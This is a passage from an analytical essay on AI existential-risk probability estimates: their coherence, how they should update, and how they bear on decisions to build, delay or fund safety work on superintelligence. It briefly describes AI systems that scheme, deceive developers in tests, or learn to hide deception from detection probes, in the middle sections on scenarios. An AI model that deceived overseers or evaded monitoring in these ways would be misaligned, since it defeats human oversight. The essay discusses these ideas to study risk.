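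Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, Alexander sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed anyway, perhaps because the systems serve a regime with abhorrent values or because a war breaks out on the way to superintelligence. The total is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, given that such systems arrive. A reader who accepts both figures can report a p(doom) of 20% only by counting extinction alone or by doubting that anyone will build such systems.

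The betting argument has well-known weaknesses. A person can refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that someone with incoherent odds can make a guaranteed profit if a careless bookmaker takes the wrong side of each bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument works best for exposing a flaw in how someone evaluates their options. The researcher in the example values a narrow ticket more than three times as highly as a broader one that pays whenever the narrow one does, which is a mistake even for someone who never gambles.

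### Coherent but far apart

Very different estimates can all be coherent. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes a hypothetical roomful of cardiologists with the same training who look at the same scans and put the probability of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. An observer would doubt the cardiologists' competence before concluding that the case was hard. The essay argues that a 15% chance of AI wiping out humanity sounds like a statement about the world but is not one. Disagreement about AI risk doesn't make any one person's estimates incoherent, because the probability axioms apply to each person's estimates separately. But it does mean that many people's estimates are far from whatever the evidence supports, and someone at 15% needs a reason to think theirs is not one of them.

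*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that the estimates stay so far apart because evidence about AI doesn't bring people together the way evidence about asteroids does. Astronomers who start with different opinions about an asteroid end up with nearly the same probability of impact, because each new observation of its orbit bears directly on the answer. With AI, the theory that systems will behave well until they can take over and the theory that institutions will keep them safe may both predict everything seen so far equally well. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and nobody's odds change. Some news may even push the two sides in opposite directions.

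A commenter replied with the example of aliens who see a Moon-sized object heading straight for their planet, which nothing has ever hit before. They would be right to expect extinction because they know physics, and the commenter thought everyday knowledge of algorithms, politics and economics could support predictions about AI in the same way. The essay's author answered that the aliens agree about how collisions work, while people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The author is right about that, but a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 seems too strong. For example, the theory that AI systems will deceive their developers makes deception in tests more likely, so tests should shift the odds at least a little. Slow convergence is a good reason to hold a moderate estimate loosely, but it doesn't make the estimate incoherent.

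The same essay objects to the phrase "permanent loss of humanity's potential". A loss is permanent only if humanity never recovers, and no finite stretch of history, real or simulated, can establish that. Forecasts of such a loss therefore cannot be scored with certainty. But people can still have credences about claims that nobody will ever verify, and the problem hardly affects forecasts of extinction.

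### One hidden fact or many accidents

Another objection to intermediate estimates is that alignment is either hard, in which case superintelligence will almost certainly end in disaster, or easy, in which case it almost certainly won't. On this view, an estimate such as 20% cannot be correct.

The argument that an estimate must be 0 or 1 because the physical chance is 0 or 1 confuses a credence with a chance. Philosophers generally accept that people should match their credences to the chances they know, a rule called the Principal Principle, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) defends it with a betting argument. But the rule requires a credence of 0 or 1 only from someone who knows which of the two the chance is. Anyone else can reasonably say 20%, just as someone who hasn't looked at a tossed coin can reasonably say 50% for heads.

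The same is true when the hidden fact is a matter of pure logic. Someone who cannot compute the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi should give a 10% chance that it is a seven, even though mathematics already determines the answer. A strict version of the axioms rules this out, because it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a problem for the strict version, since a middling credence seems more reasonable than a confident guess when a person has no idea whether a statement is a logical truth.

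The chance that alignment fails may also lie between the extremes. Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AI systems will want to eliminate humanity, given the effort companies are making now, and a 50% chance if they did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. On this view, the outcome depends on how hard people work as well as on how hard the problem is.

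A commenter on *Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk* proposes dropping the probabilities and asking people only whether they expect dangerous AI soon or late, and whether they expect alignment to be hard or easy. Their answers would reveal more about their reasons than a percentage does. But someone who is 55% confident that alignment is easy would give the same answer as someone who is 99% confident, although the first has much more reason to worry.

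The complaint is right that two estimates of 20% can describe very different situations. Suppose ten developers are each about to build a superintelligence. Person C thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is hopeless, in which case any of the ten would cause a catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it is easy, in which case none would. Person D thinks each project carries an independent risk of about 2.2%, which also comes to 20% over all ten (1 − 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.20).

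| | Person C: one hidden fact | Person D: ten independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from all ten projects | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if five of them are cancelled | 20% | 11% |
| Remaining risk once the first has proved safe | 0% | 18% |

One success would completely reassure C but hardly reassure D. D would expect cancelling half the projects to nearly halve the risk, while C would expect it to make no difference.

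Evidence about a hidden fact doesn't always accumulate so quickly. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, also by Alexander, gives the example of sending weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk that Vladimir Putin will use a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other the risk is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass without incident should lower their credence in the dangerous theory only from 50% to 48.5%. About 35 safe deliveries would lower it to 33%. If the risk from releasing new AI models is like this, a few harmless releases are very weak evidence that the next one is safe, and it is reasonable for someone's estimate to barely move after each of them.

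### Expecting to become more worried

Coherence also limits how people can expect their estimates to change. If someone whose estimate is 20% knew that next year's evidence would raise it to 30%, they would already have a reason to raise it. More generally, a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is.

This limits the chance of a large change. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and their credences are reliable, so that catastrophe follows nine times out of ten when they reach 90%. If *q* is the chance that they ever reach 90%, the chance of catastrophe is at least 0.9*q*. That cannot be more than 20%, so *q* is at most 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 22%. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith gives the general rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that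 their credence will grow *x*-fold.

The rule most constrains people with very low estimates. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million and later called even that too generous, though he also doubts that estimating it makes methodological sense. Someone at one in five million must think there is at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that justifies an estimate of 0.2%. Similarly, a sceptic might put the risk below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument for it. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and publication would raise their estimate above 1%, then their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. People who are nearly certain of doom face the same limit, since someone at 99.99% must think there is at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

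Carlsmith shows that a rational person can sometimes predict which way their credence will move, contrary to what some people conclude. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, is 99% confident that they will become slightly more certain. The expected change in their credence is still zero, because the 1% chance of a huge fall balances the likely tiny rise.

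Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% will usually expect good news, because they think things will probably turn out well. They can coherently give up to an 82% chance that their estimate will one day fall to 2%. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* reports a fall from about 5% to about 1%, which a person at 5% could have thought up to 96% likely. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* explains Robins's rise from 3.38% to 17.42%, which should have seemed at most 19% likely beforehand. Coherent people do get surprises of that size, but most of his rise came from a new formula rather than news.

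A person with a low or moderate estimate should sometimes expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passenger therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and becoming slightly more worried, as the risk rises from 8% to 10%. If their estimate jumps to 50% instead, either they have learned something unexpected about the size of the waterfall or their 10% was never a serious estimate. Similarly, if a person expects superintelligence and thinks they will probably survive it, their estimate should rise slightly as superintelligence gets closer and fall once the danger has passed.

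Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. His 2021 estimate of 5% included a 65% chance that someone would build the dangerous systems, so it implied a risk of about 8% if they existed. When he imagined facing machines that outstrip humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest. He attributes the error to relying on his gut, which doesn't react to things that still seem abstract.

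He illustrates it with GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put doom at 50% after seeing such a model but at 10% otherwise. Their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Before seeing the model, though, the same person may guess that they would put doom at only 20% if it were scary smart, and so report 18%. They would then agree in advance that, if the model turned out to be scary smart, they would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They would regret the sale when the ticket seemed worth $50 to them.

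All of this assumes that the later credence deserves trust. The Principle of Reflection requires people to defer to their future credences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several counterexamples. Someone who has taken a drug that will make them believe they can fly should not become more confident now that they can. Someone who knows they will forget last night's dinner should not become unsure today of what they ate. Carlsmith adds the example of a person with a phobia who knows they will overestimate the risk of a crash once they are on board. A researcher who is about to join a company full of worried colleagues may similarly expect to absorb their fear, and should adopt it early only to the extent that it reflects what those colleagues know. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, and he thinks he must trust that self equally if it turns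 out to be less afraid.

Real people's estimates also move for reasons that have little to do with new evidence. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for disaster seems oddly specific to him. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are considering. Someone whose estimate swings between 5% and 40% in this way is not following Bayes' rule, but may still be reporting their confusion honestly. An average of their estimates over many days would be a better summary than any single one.

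Consistency alone is a poor reason to defend an old estimate. Carlsmith imagines a person who is badgered into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰, changes it to one in 10⁴⁰, and is then accused of a ten-billion-fold inconsistency. But the person hadn't worked out what to expect of later estimates when giving the first. When Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5% estimate, he preferred to say "oops" rather than look for evidence that would have justified the change.

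### What kind of world fits the number

An estimate can satisfy every rule so far and still seem not to match any view of the world that someone could hold. In a 2023 forum discussion, a participant who put the probability of doom at about 70% called estimates below 20% very unreasonable. Another objected that 70% and 20% are not so far apart, since evidence with a likelihood ratio of about nine would move a person from one to the other, and moving from 90% to 99% takes stronger evidence. The first participant accepted the arithmetic but could not picture the world that the lower estimate implied. They expected AI to go badly unless something unusual happened, while a person at 10% or 20% seemed to expect it to go well by default. They could imagine believing that only by ignoring how soon superintelligence might come or how little anyone understands alignment.

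The other participant replied that people don't usually get to 20% by believing that AI is safe by default. They also expected disaster if people made only a small effort to avoid it, but they expected a large effort and saw several things that could help. Researchers might find a fairly simple description of kindness that works as a training target. Perhaps any intelligent system would arrive at enough of morality. AI might help people coordinate, perhaps after an alarming accident. Developers might also use AI to do far more alignment research. Together these brought the estimate down to 20–30%.

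The arithmetic supports this reply if the safeguards fail independently. If each of four safeguards has a 30% chance of saving humanity, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so humanity probably survives even though each safeguard will probably fail. But if they all fail in the same circumstances, the risk remains 70%. Two people who agree on each safeguard's chance of working could therefore estimate the risk at 24% and 70% respectively, because they disagree about whether the safeguards fail together.

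The person at 70% could also picture survival, though they thought it unlikely. About two-thirds of their hope was that people would agree not to build the most dangerous systems for several years. The rest was that alignment would turn out to have a workable target, with honesty as the best candidate. They gave each of these only about a 20% chance.

Another forum user asked people with estimates of 1–10% what happens in the other 90–99% of cases. One answer described a future with no sudden leaps in ability, where researchers roughly know what the next systems can do and governments pass strict laws before any system could take over. Training produces AI that is slightly misaligned but does not aim to kill anyone. Humans eventually retire and AI systems run the world. The writer gave a single-digit percentage chance of a sudden takeover that kills everyone, but a higher chance of extinction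 or disempowerment overall. Several readers wondered whether the people in this scenario had kept control of their future. This suggests that some low estimates depend on counting a peaceful loss of control as a success.

Alexander's most likely scenario shows more clearly how a single picture can support a moderate estimate. In the early 2030s, AI systems as good as the best human researchers work on alignment, and some of them behave in ways that look like scheming. Researchers develop probes that detect deception, but training against the probes sometimes teaches the systems to hide it better. In his main version the researchers win this arms race, but he says there is an obvious variation in which they lose. He compares the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, because misalignment would have to get through the holes in all of them. Someone who believes this story expects a contest that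 the defenders will probably win but could lose, rather than a safe world with a few freak accidents.

Pessimists answer that a superintelligence will look for the holes. Another forum writer argued that once AI is more capable than humans, even the smallest flaw in its alignment can lead to disaster, so every loophole has to be closed. If that is right, the safeguards are not independent, because the same intelligence defeats them all. Grace suspects, though she admits this may be unfair, that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they see a weak incentive as irresistible and a law with gaps as worthless. Much of the difference between an estimate of 20% and one of 80% depends on whether an AI could defeat every safeguard. A system only somewhat more capable than its overseers might fail to get past several imperfect defences, but a vastly more capable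 one would probably succeed. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the order in which such systems arrive, which nobody knows yet.

### Whether a survey answer is a credence

All these tests assume that a person's estimate reflects a credence they actually hold. This is reasonable for Carlsmith or Alexander, who have published their reasons, but less clearly so for a machine-learning researcher who quickly enters a number in a survey.

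In a forum discussion of why researchers in the field react so calmly to their own survey answers, one participant doubted that a probability of extinction describes most of these researchers' state of mind well. The participant thought they distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence and so don't consider extinction as a possible outcome, and that they give a figure when surveyed but don't use it in their thinking. Another forum user suspected that 5% often means "I can't rule it out", and asked why so few people choose 0.1% or 0.001% when the uncertainties span several orders of magnitude. The commenter on Nielsen's notes thought people mostly use p(doom) to signal which camp they belong to.

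Calm behaviour alone doesn't prove that the belief is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can have finely graded beliefs not tied to any preference or action. A better test is whether the number fits the person's other answers and changes when they learn something relevant. The AI Impacts respondents did poorly on a test of this kind, giving very different forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations", although different people answered the two questions. The 42 people who estimated both Carlsmith's stages and the total risk were more consistent, but they were already interested in the subject.

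The average of a group's estimates can also be moderate when few or none of its members hold a moderate view. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) distinguishes experts who see AI as a tool that people can control, and give low estimates, from experts who see it as an agent that people cannot control, and give high ones. However, an individual who can't decide between the two views does have a moderate credence, and can be asked what evidence would change it.

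## How a probability bears on what to do

What someone with a 10% credence in AI catastrophe should do depends on how much people would gain if superintelligence went well, how much they would lose if it went badly, and how much waiting would lower the risk. Two simple rules combine these quantities. A threshold rule compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and a delay rule compares building it now with building it later at a lower risk. People who argue from a p(doom) often apply the rule for one choice when they face the other.

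### Now or never

Take life without superintelligence as the baseline. Building it brings a benefit *B* if it goes well, which has probability 1 − *p*, and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability *p*. On average, building it is better than never building it if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which someone would go ahead. It is 50% if the benefit of success equals the harm of catastrophe, and 10% if the benefit is a ninth of the harm.

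In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives an everyday case. A taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, five minutes is about a four-millionth of the time they could lose, so the threshold for accepting the risk is about one in four million. A 1% risk is far above that, so the passenger should refuse.

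In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for a person's threshold for AI, and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk. By the threshold rule, a 2% threshold implies that Aaronson values success at one forty-ninth of what a catastrophe would destroy.

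Häggström does not give a value for the Faust parameter. He thinks it is far above 10⁻³⁰, because even crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global disaster, and far below the present risk from AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He finds it hard to draw a line between the two. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. He considers that a very serious objection to releasing a product, but he is not prepared to forbid the release on that calculation alone.

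He also warns against applying the 2% to each new model. A company that accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept it for GPT-6 too, and its competitors would accept it for every new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After 35 releases, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51%. To keep the total risk to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

This calculation treats the risk from each release as independent. If one unknown fact determined the outcome of every release, the total risk would stay at 2%, but later models are more capable, so nobody can assume that the same fact settles the outcome for all of them. A Faust parameter makes more sense as a limit on the total risk from AI development, which is how Häggström presents Aaronson's version.

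### Now or later

Most people who want to stop AI development want to wait until superintelligence is safer rather than give it up forever. The threshold rule does not cover the option of waiting.

Let a good outcome be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, so that going ahead today is worth 1 − *p*. Waiting lowers the risk from *p* to *q*, but costs a fraction *c* of the future's value, perhaps because people die before AI can find cures for their diseases. Going ahead later is then worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*), and delay pays if

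(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *c* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

| Risk now | Risk after the delay | Highest cost at which delay pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% of the future's value |
| 10% | 2% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 49% | 2.0% |

Two people who both put the risk at 10% may therefore disagree about a pause that would sacrifice 5% of the future's value. Someone who expects the pause to cut the risk to 2% should support it, while someone who expects it to cut the risk only to 8% should oppose it. A third person who puts the risk at 50% but thinks a pause would achieve almost nothing should be willing to sacrifice less for it than either of them. The level of risk matters mainly as a limit on the possible reduction, since someone who puts the risk at 1% cannot expect any delay to remove more than one percentage point.

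A risk can also be acceptable by the threshold rule and still not be worth taking yet. Someone with a Faust parameter of 20% who puts the risk at 10% should prefer superintelligence now to never having it. But if a delay that loses 1% of the future's value would cut the risk to 2%, the expected value of going ahead later is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97% of the future's value, compared with 90% for going ahead now.

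The downside of waiting depends on whose future counts. For people now alive, the main downside is the chance of dying in the meantime. For someone who gives equal weight to people in the distant future, a year is a tiny part of what is at stake, and the main downside is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, someone with this view who puts the AI risk at 10% should wait another year only if waiting would lower the AI risk by at least 0.09 percentage points.

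Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) works out the best time to launch AGI on this basis. In the model, safety work eventually slows down, and from then on waiting adds more danger than it removes. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, and found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

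### Prosperity against survival

Economists have tried to put real numbers into these rules. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. Another year of running the AI brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and a gain of 10%, so the society should keep running it. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and the society should stop.

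How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, or log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2 or 3, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume.

| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
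|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In this model, the decision to run the AI depends heavily on the level of risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, a year of running it costs 12% of consumption from the start, and the society should never switch it on, even with log utility. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the argument, and nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

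Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model by letting the society pause first. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in 2025, the results included cases in which pausing was the best choice.

Medical advances from AI could sharply raise the acceptable risk of catastrophe, because extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but longer lives do not lose their value in the same way. In his slides, Jones (2025) puts the acceptable risk at 25% if AI would halve death rates, even with a risk aversion of 3. He reasons that death from cancer and death from AI are the same to the person who dies, so only the total risk of death matters.

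Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare an ordinary future, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year, but AI may cause human extinction at the moment of takeover. They discount future well-being by 3% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, their preferred value, society should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% with log utility and falls to about one in 87,000 with a risk aversion of 2.

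By the threshold rule, a limit of 0.28% means that the ordinary future already has 99.7% of the value of the AI future. That percentage comes largely from an assumption about how good life is today. The published limits correspond to a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, roughly as if a person could subsist on a dollar a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses six times. Changing only that multiple to six raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner call this uncharted territory and urge caution with their results. Their 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that a moderate estimate rules out going ahead.

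### How much to spend

The case for spending money to reduce the risk is less sensitive to these assumptions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. In the published version, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

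Jones acknowledges that the 5% depends on how effective the spending is. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys. The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year could backfire, since many people in the field already accuse each other of making the danger worse.

If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in all. The value is the same whether the risk falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 50% to 49.9%. It depends on the size of the cut, so a high risk does not by itself make a programme worthwhile. Gowers similarly calculates that mathematicians who cut the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives worldwide on average.

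Growiec and Prettner find that, even with log utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The delay rule gives the same answer. Removing the risk is worth up to 10% of the future's value, and in an economy growing by 30% a year, losing seven-eighths of consumption reduces total well-being by only about 10%, because seven years of growth would bring consumption back to where it started. Most of the money would come from an economy that exists only if AI goes well, so the figure is not a guide to today's budgets.

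### Counting only people now alive

The strongest case for accepting a high risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make existential risk an academic subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

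He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live, and that an aligned superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below 97% is worth taking. This is the threshold rule with a loss of 40 years and a benefit of 1,360. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

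Bostrom then adds the option of waiting. The figures below, from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are the delays that give people now alive the longest expected lives. The yearly reductions in risk are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%.

| Reduction in risk per year of waiting | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
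| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% should launch at once if safety work achieves almost nothing, because people would die during a delay while the risk barely fell. If safety work is very fast, a short delay is enough. The longest delays are best when safety work progresses at a rate between these two.

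The delays are short partly because Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate matches an average of 40 years left to live, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most deaths come late in life. Using 0.76% in his formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and expects it to fall by 10% a year. The right delay would be somewhat shorter, since death rates among people now alive will rise as they age. But someone who counts only people now alive may still have good reason to wait for years.

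The threshold for launching now instead of never also depends on how much people discount the future. If they care 3% less about each year than about the one before, the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push the work towards less careful countries, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when it resumes.

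### Future people, and bets that risk everything

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and including them can reverse his conclusion. Extinction would deprive people now alive of their remaining decades, but it would also prevent every later life. Häggström cites Bostrom's earlier estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, over a million times the present population. If future people count equally, the loss from waiting a few years is tiny by comparison, so even a small risk reduction can justify a long delay. Bostrom mentions that he reached a similar conclusion in 2003.

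Discounting can make this loss look small. Growiec and Prettner find that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, certain extinction 196 years after an AI takeover is as bad as a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. A reader who finds that absurd has a reason to distrust the discount rate, at least as a measure of how much future people matter.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's omission of future people and argues that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Whether anyone may impose such a risk on others is a separate question.

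Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another replied that low birth rates and everyday spending suggest that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics, but that it may be part of a better one. Both sides could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to launch superintelligence.

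The threshold also does not account for how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the probability in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, as one critic pointed out, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years would be borderline acceptable, though few people would accept such a launch.

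Risk aversion gives living people a further reason for caution. Bostrom grants that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he accounts for this with a utility curve from health economics. But someone whose preferences fit that curve would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Many people would surely refuse that too, and for them his thresholds are too high.

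Another objection is that nobody should stake everything on one bet. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of doubling everything humanity values and a 10% chance of destroying it. The gamble multiplies expected value by 1.8, so someone who maximises expected value would take it repeatedly. After 20 rounds the expected value is about 127,000 times its starting value, but the chance that anything is left is only 12%. Investors reduce the risk of losing everything by betting only part of their wealth each time. Humanity may not be able to do the same with a superintelligence that could take over everywhere.

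This is a good argument for a lower threshold, particularly if more gambles will follow. But it can't support a threshold of zero, because every action carries some tiny chance of causing a global catastrophe, and refusing to build superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to pandemics and nuclear war.

### If the danger never ends

Counting future generations does not always make reducing the risk from AI enormously valuable. David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think existential risk is high and will stay high should put a lower value on reducing any one risk, because if humanity survives that one, another will probably destroy it soon afterwards.

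If humanity faces a constant existential risk of *r* per century, it will last 1/*r* centuries on average, or five centuries if the risk is 20%. Lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point then adds only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 centuries, or five years, to humanity's expected future. If the risk after the AI transition were only 0.1% per century, humanity would last 1,000 centuries on average, and the same reduction would add ten centuries, which is 200 times as much. So the more pessimistic someone is about the long run, the less they should expect to gain from reducing AI risk. Growiec and Prettner similarly account for other causes of extinction by adding a constant background risk to the discount rate.

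The philosopher Toby Ord had already given a possible answer in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with AI contributing most of it, but thought the danger might be temporary. In his view, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself before becoming wise enough to avoid doing so. If it survives long enough to bring the risks under control, it could have a very long future, so getting through this period safely would be worth a great deal.

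Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall very far, and fairly soon, and he doubts that greater wisdom or settlements on other planets would be enough. AI makes Ord's answer more plausible in one respect. The danger may be greatest around the arrival of the first superintelligence, and an aligned one could help protect humanity from other dangers. But AI could also prolong the danger. Growiec and Prettner point out that it might design deadly pathogens, and that a system that was aligned at first but could not be corrected might cause extinction decades later.

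Thorstad's argument does not affect the case for protecting people now alive. Reducing the risk by one percentage point still saves about 80 million of them on average, whatever happens in later centuries.

### Why 10% is no Pascal's mugging

Some sceptics suspect that any argument from the probability of extinction is a trick, in which a huge loss makes up for a negligible chance. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger promises more. However unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, some reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

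Häggström takes this problem seriously for very small risks. Using some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the distant future, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ implies trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who consistently acted on such calculations would never cross a street. Decision theorists have not agreed on how to handle these cases, which is partly why Häggström hesitates over a one-in-a-million risk.

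The argument for taking a 10% risk seriously, by contrast, depends on neither a tiny probability nor an astronomical number of people. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 10% risk means about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a thousand, and everyone not yet born, would still have to take it into account. People routinely act on much smaller risks when they wear seat belts or insure their homes. A sceptic can reasonably argue that the evidence supports a probability far below 10%.

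The worry about Pascal's mugging still applies to individuals in a weaker form, because one person's effect on the risk may be tiny even if the risk itself is large. A researcher who lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion almost certainly makes no difference to the outcome, but saves about eight lives on average. Voters in a large election are in a similar position, and few people think voting is a case of Pascal's mugging. The worry is stronger when someone puts the whole risk at one in a trillion and justifies acting on it by the vast number of future people.

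## Strategies defended with a moderate estimate

People with moderate estimates draw very different conclusions from them. Some argue only that the risk is high enough to justify devoting money and careers to reducing it. Others want to try many partial measures at once, to build frontier AI more carefully than their competitors would, or to pause. Each strategy also depends on beliefs about what would lower the risk, and by how much.

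### A floor of 10%

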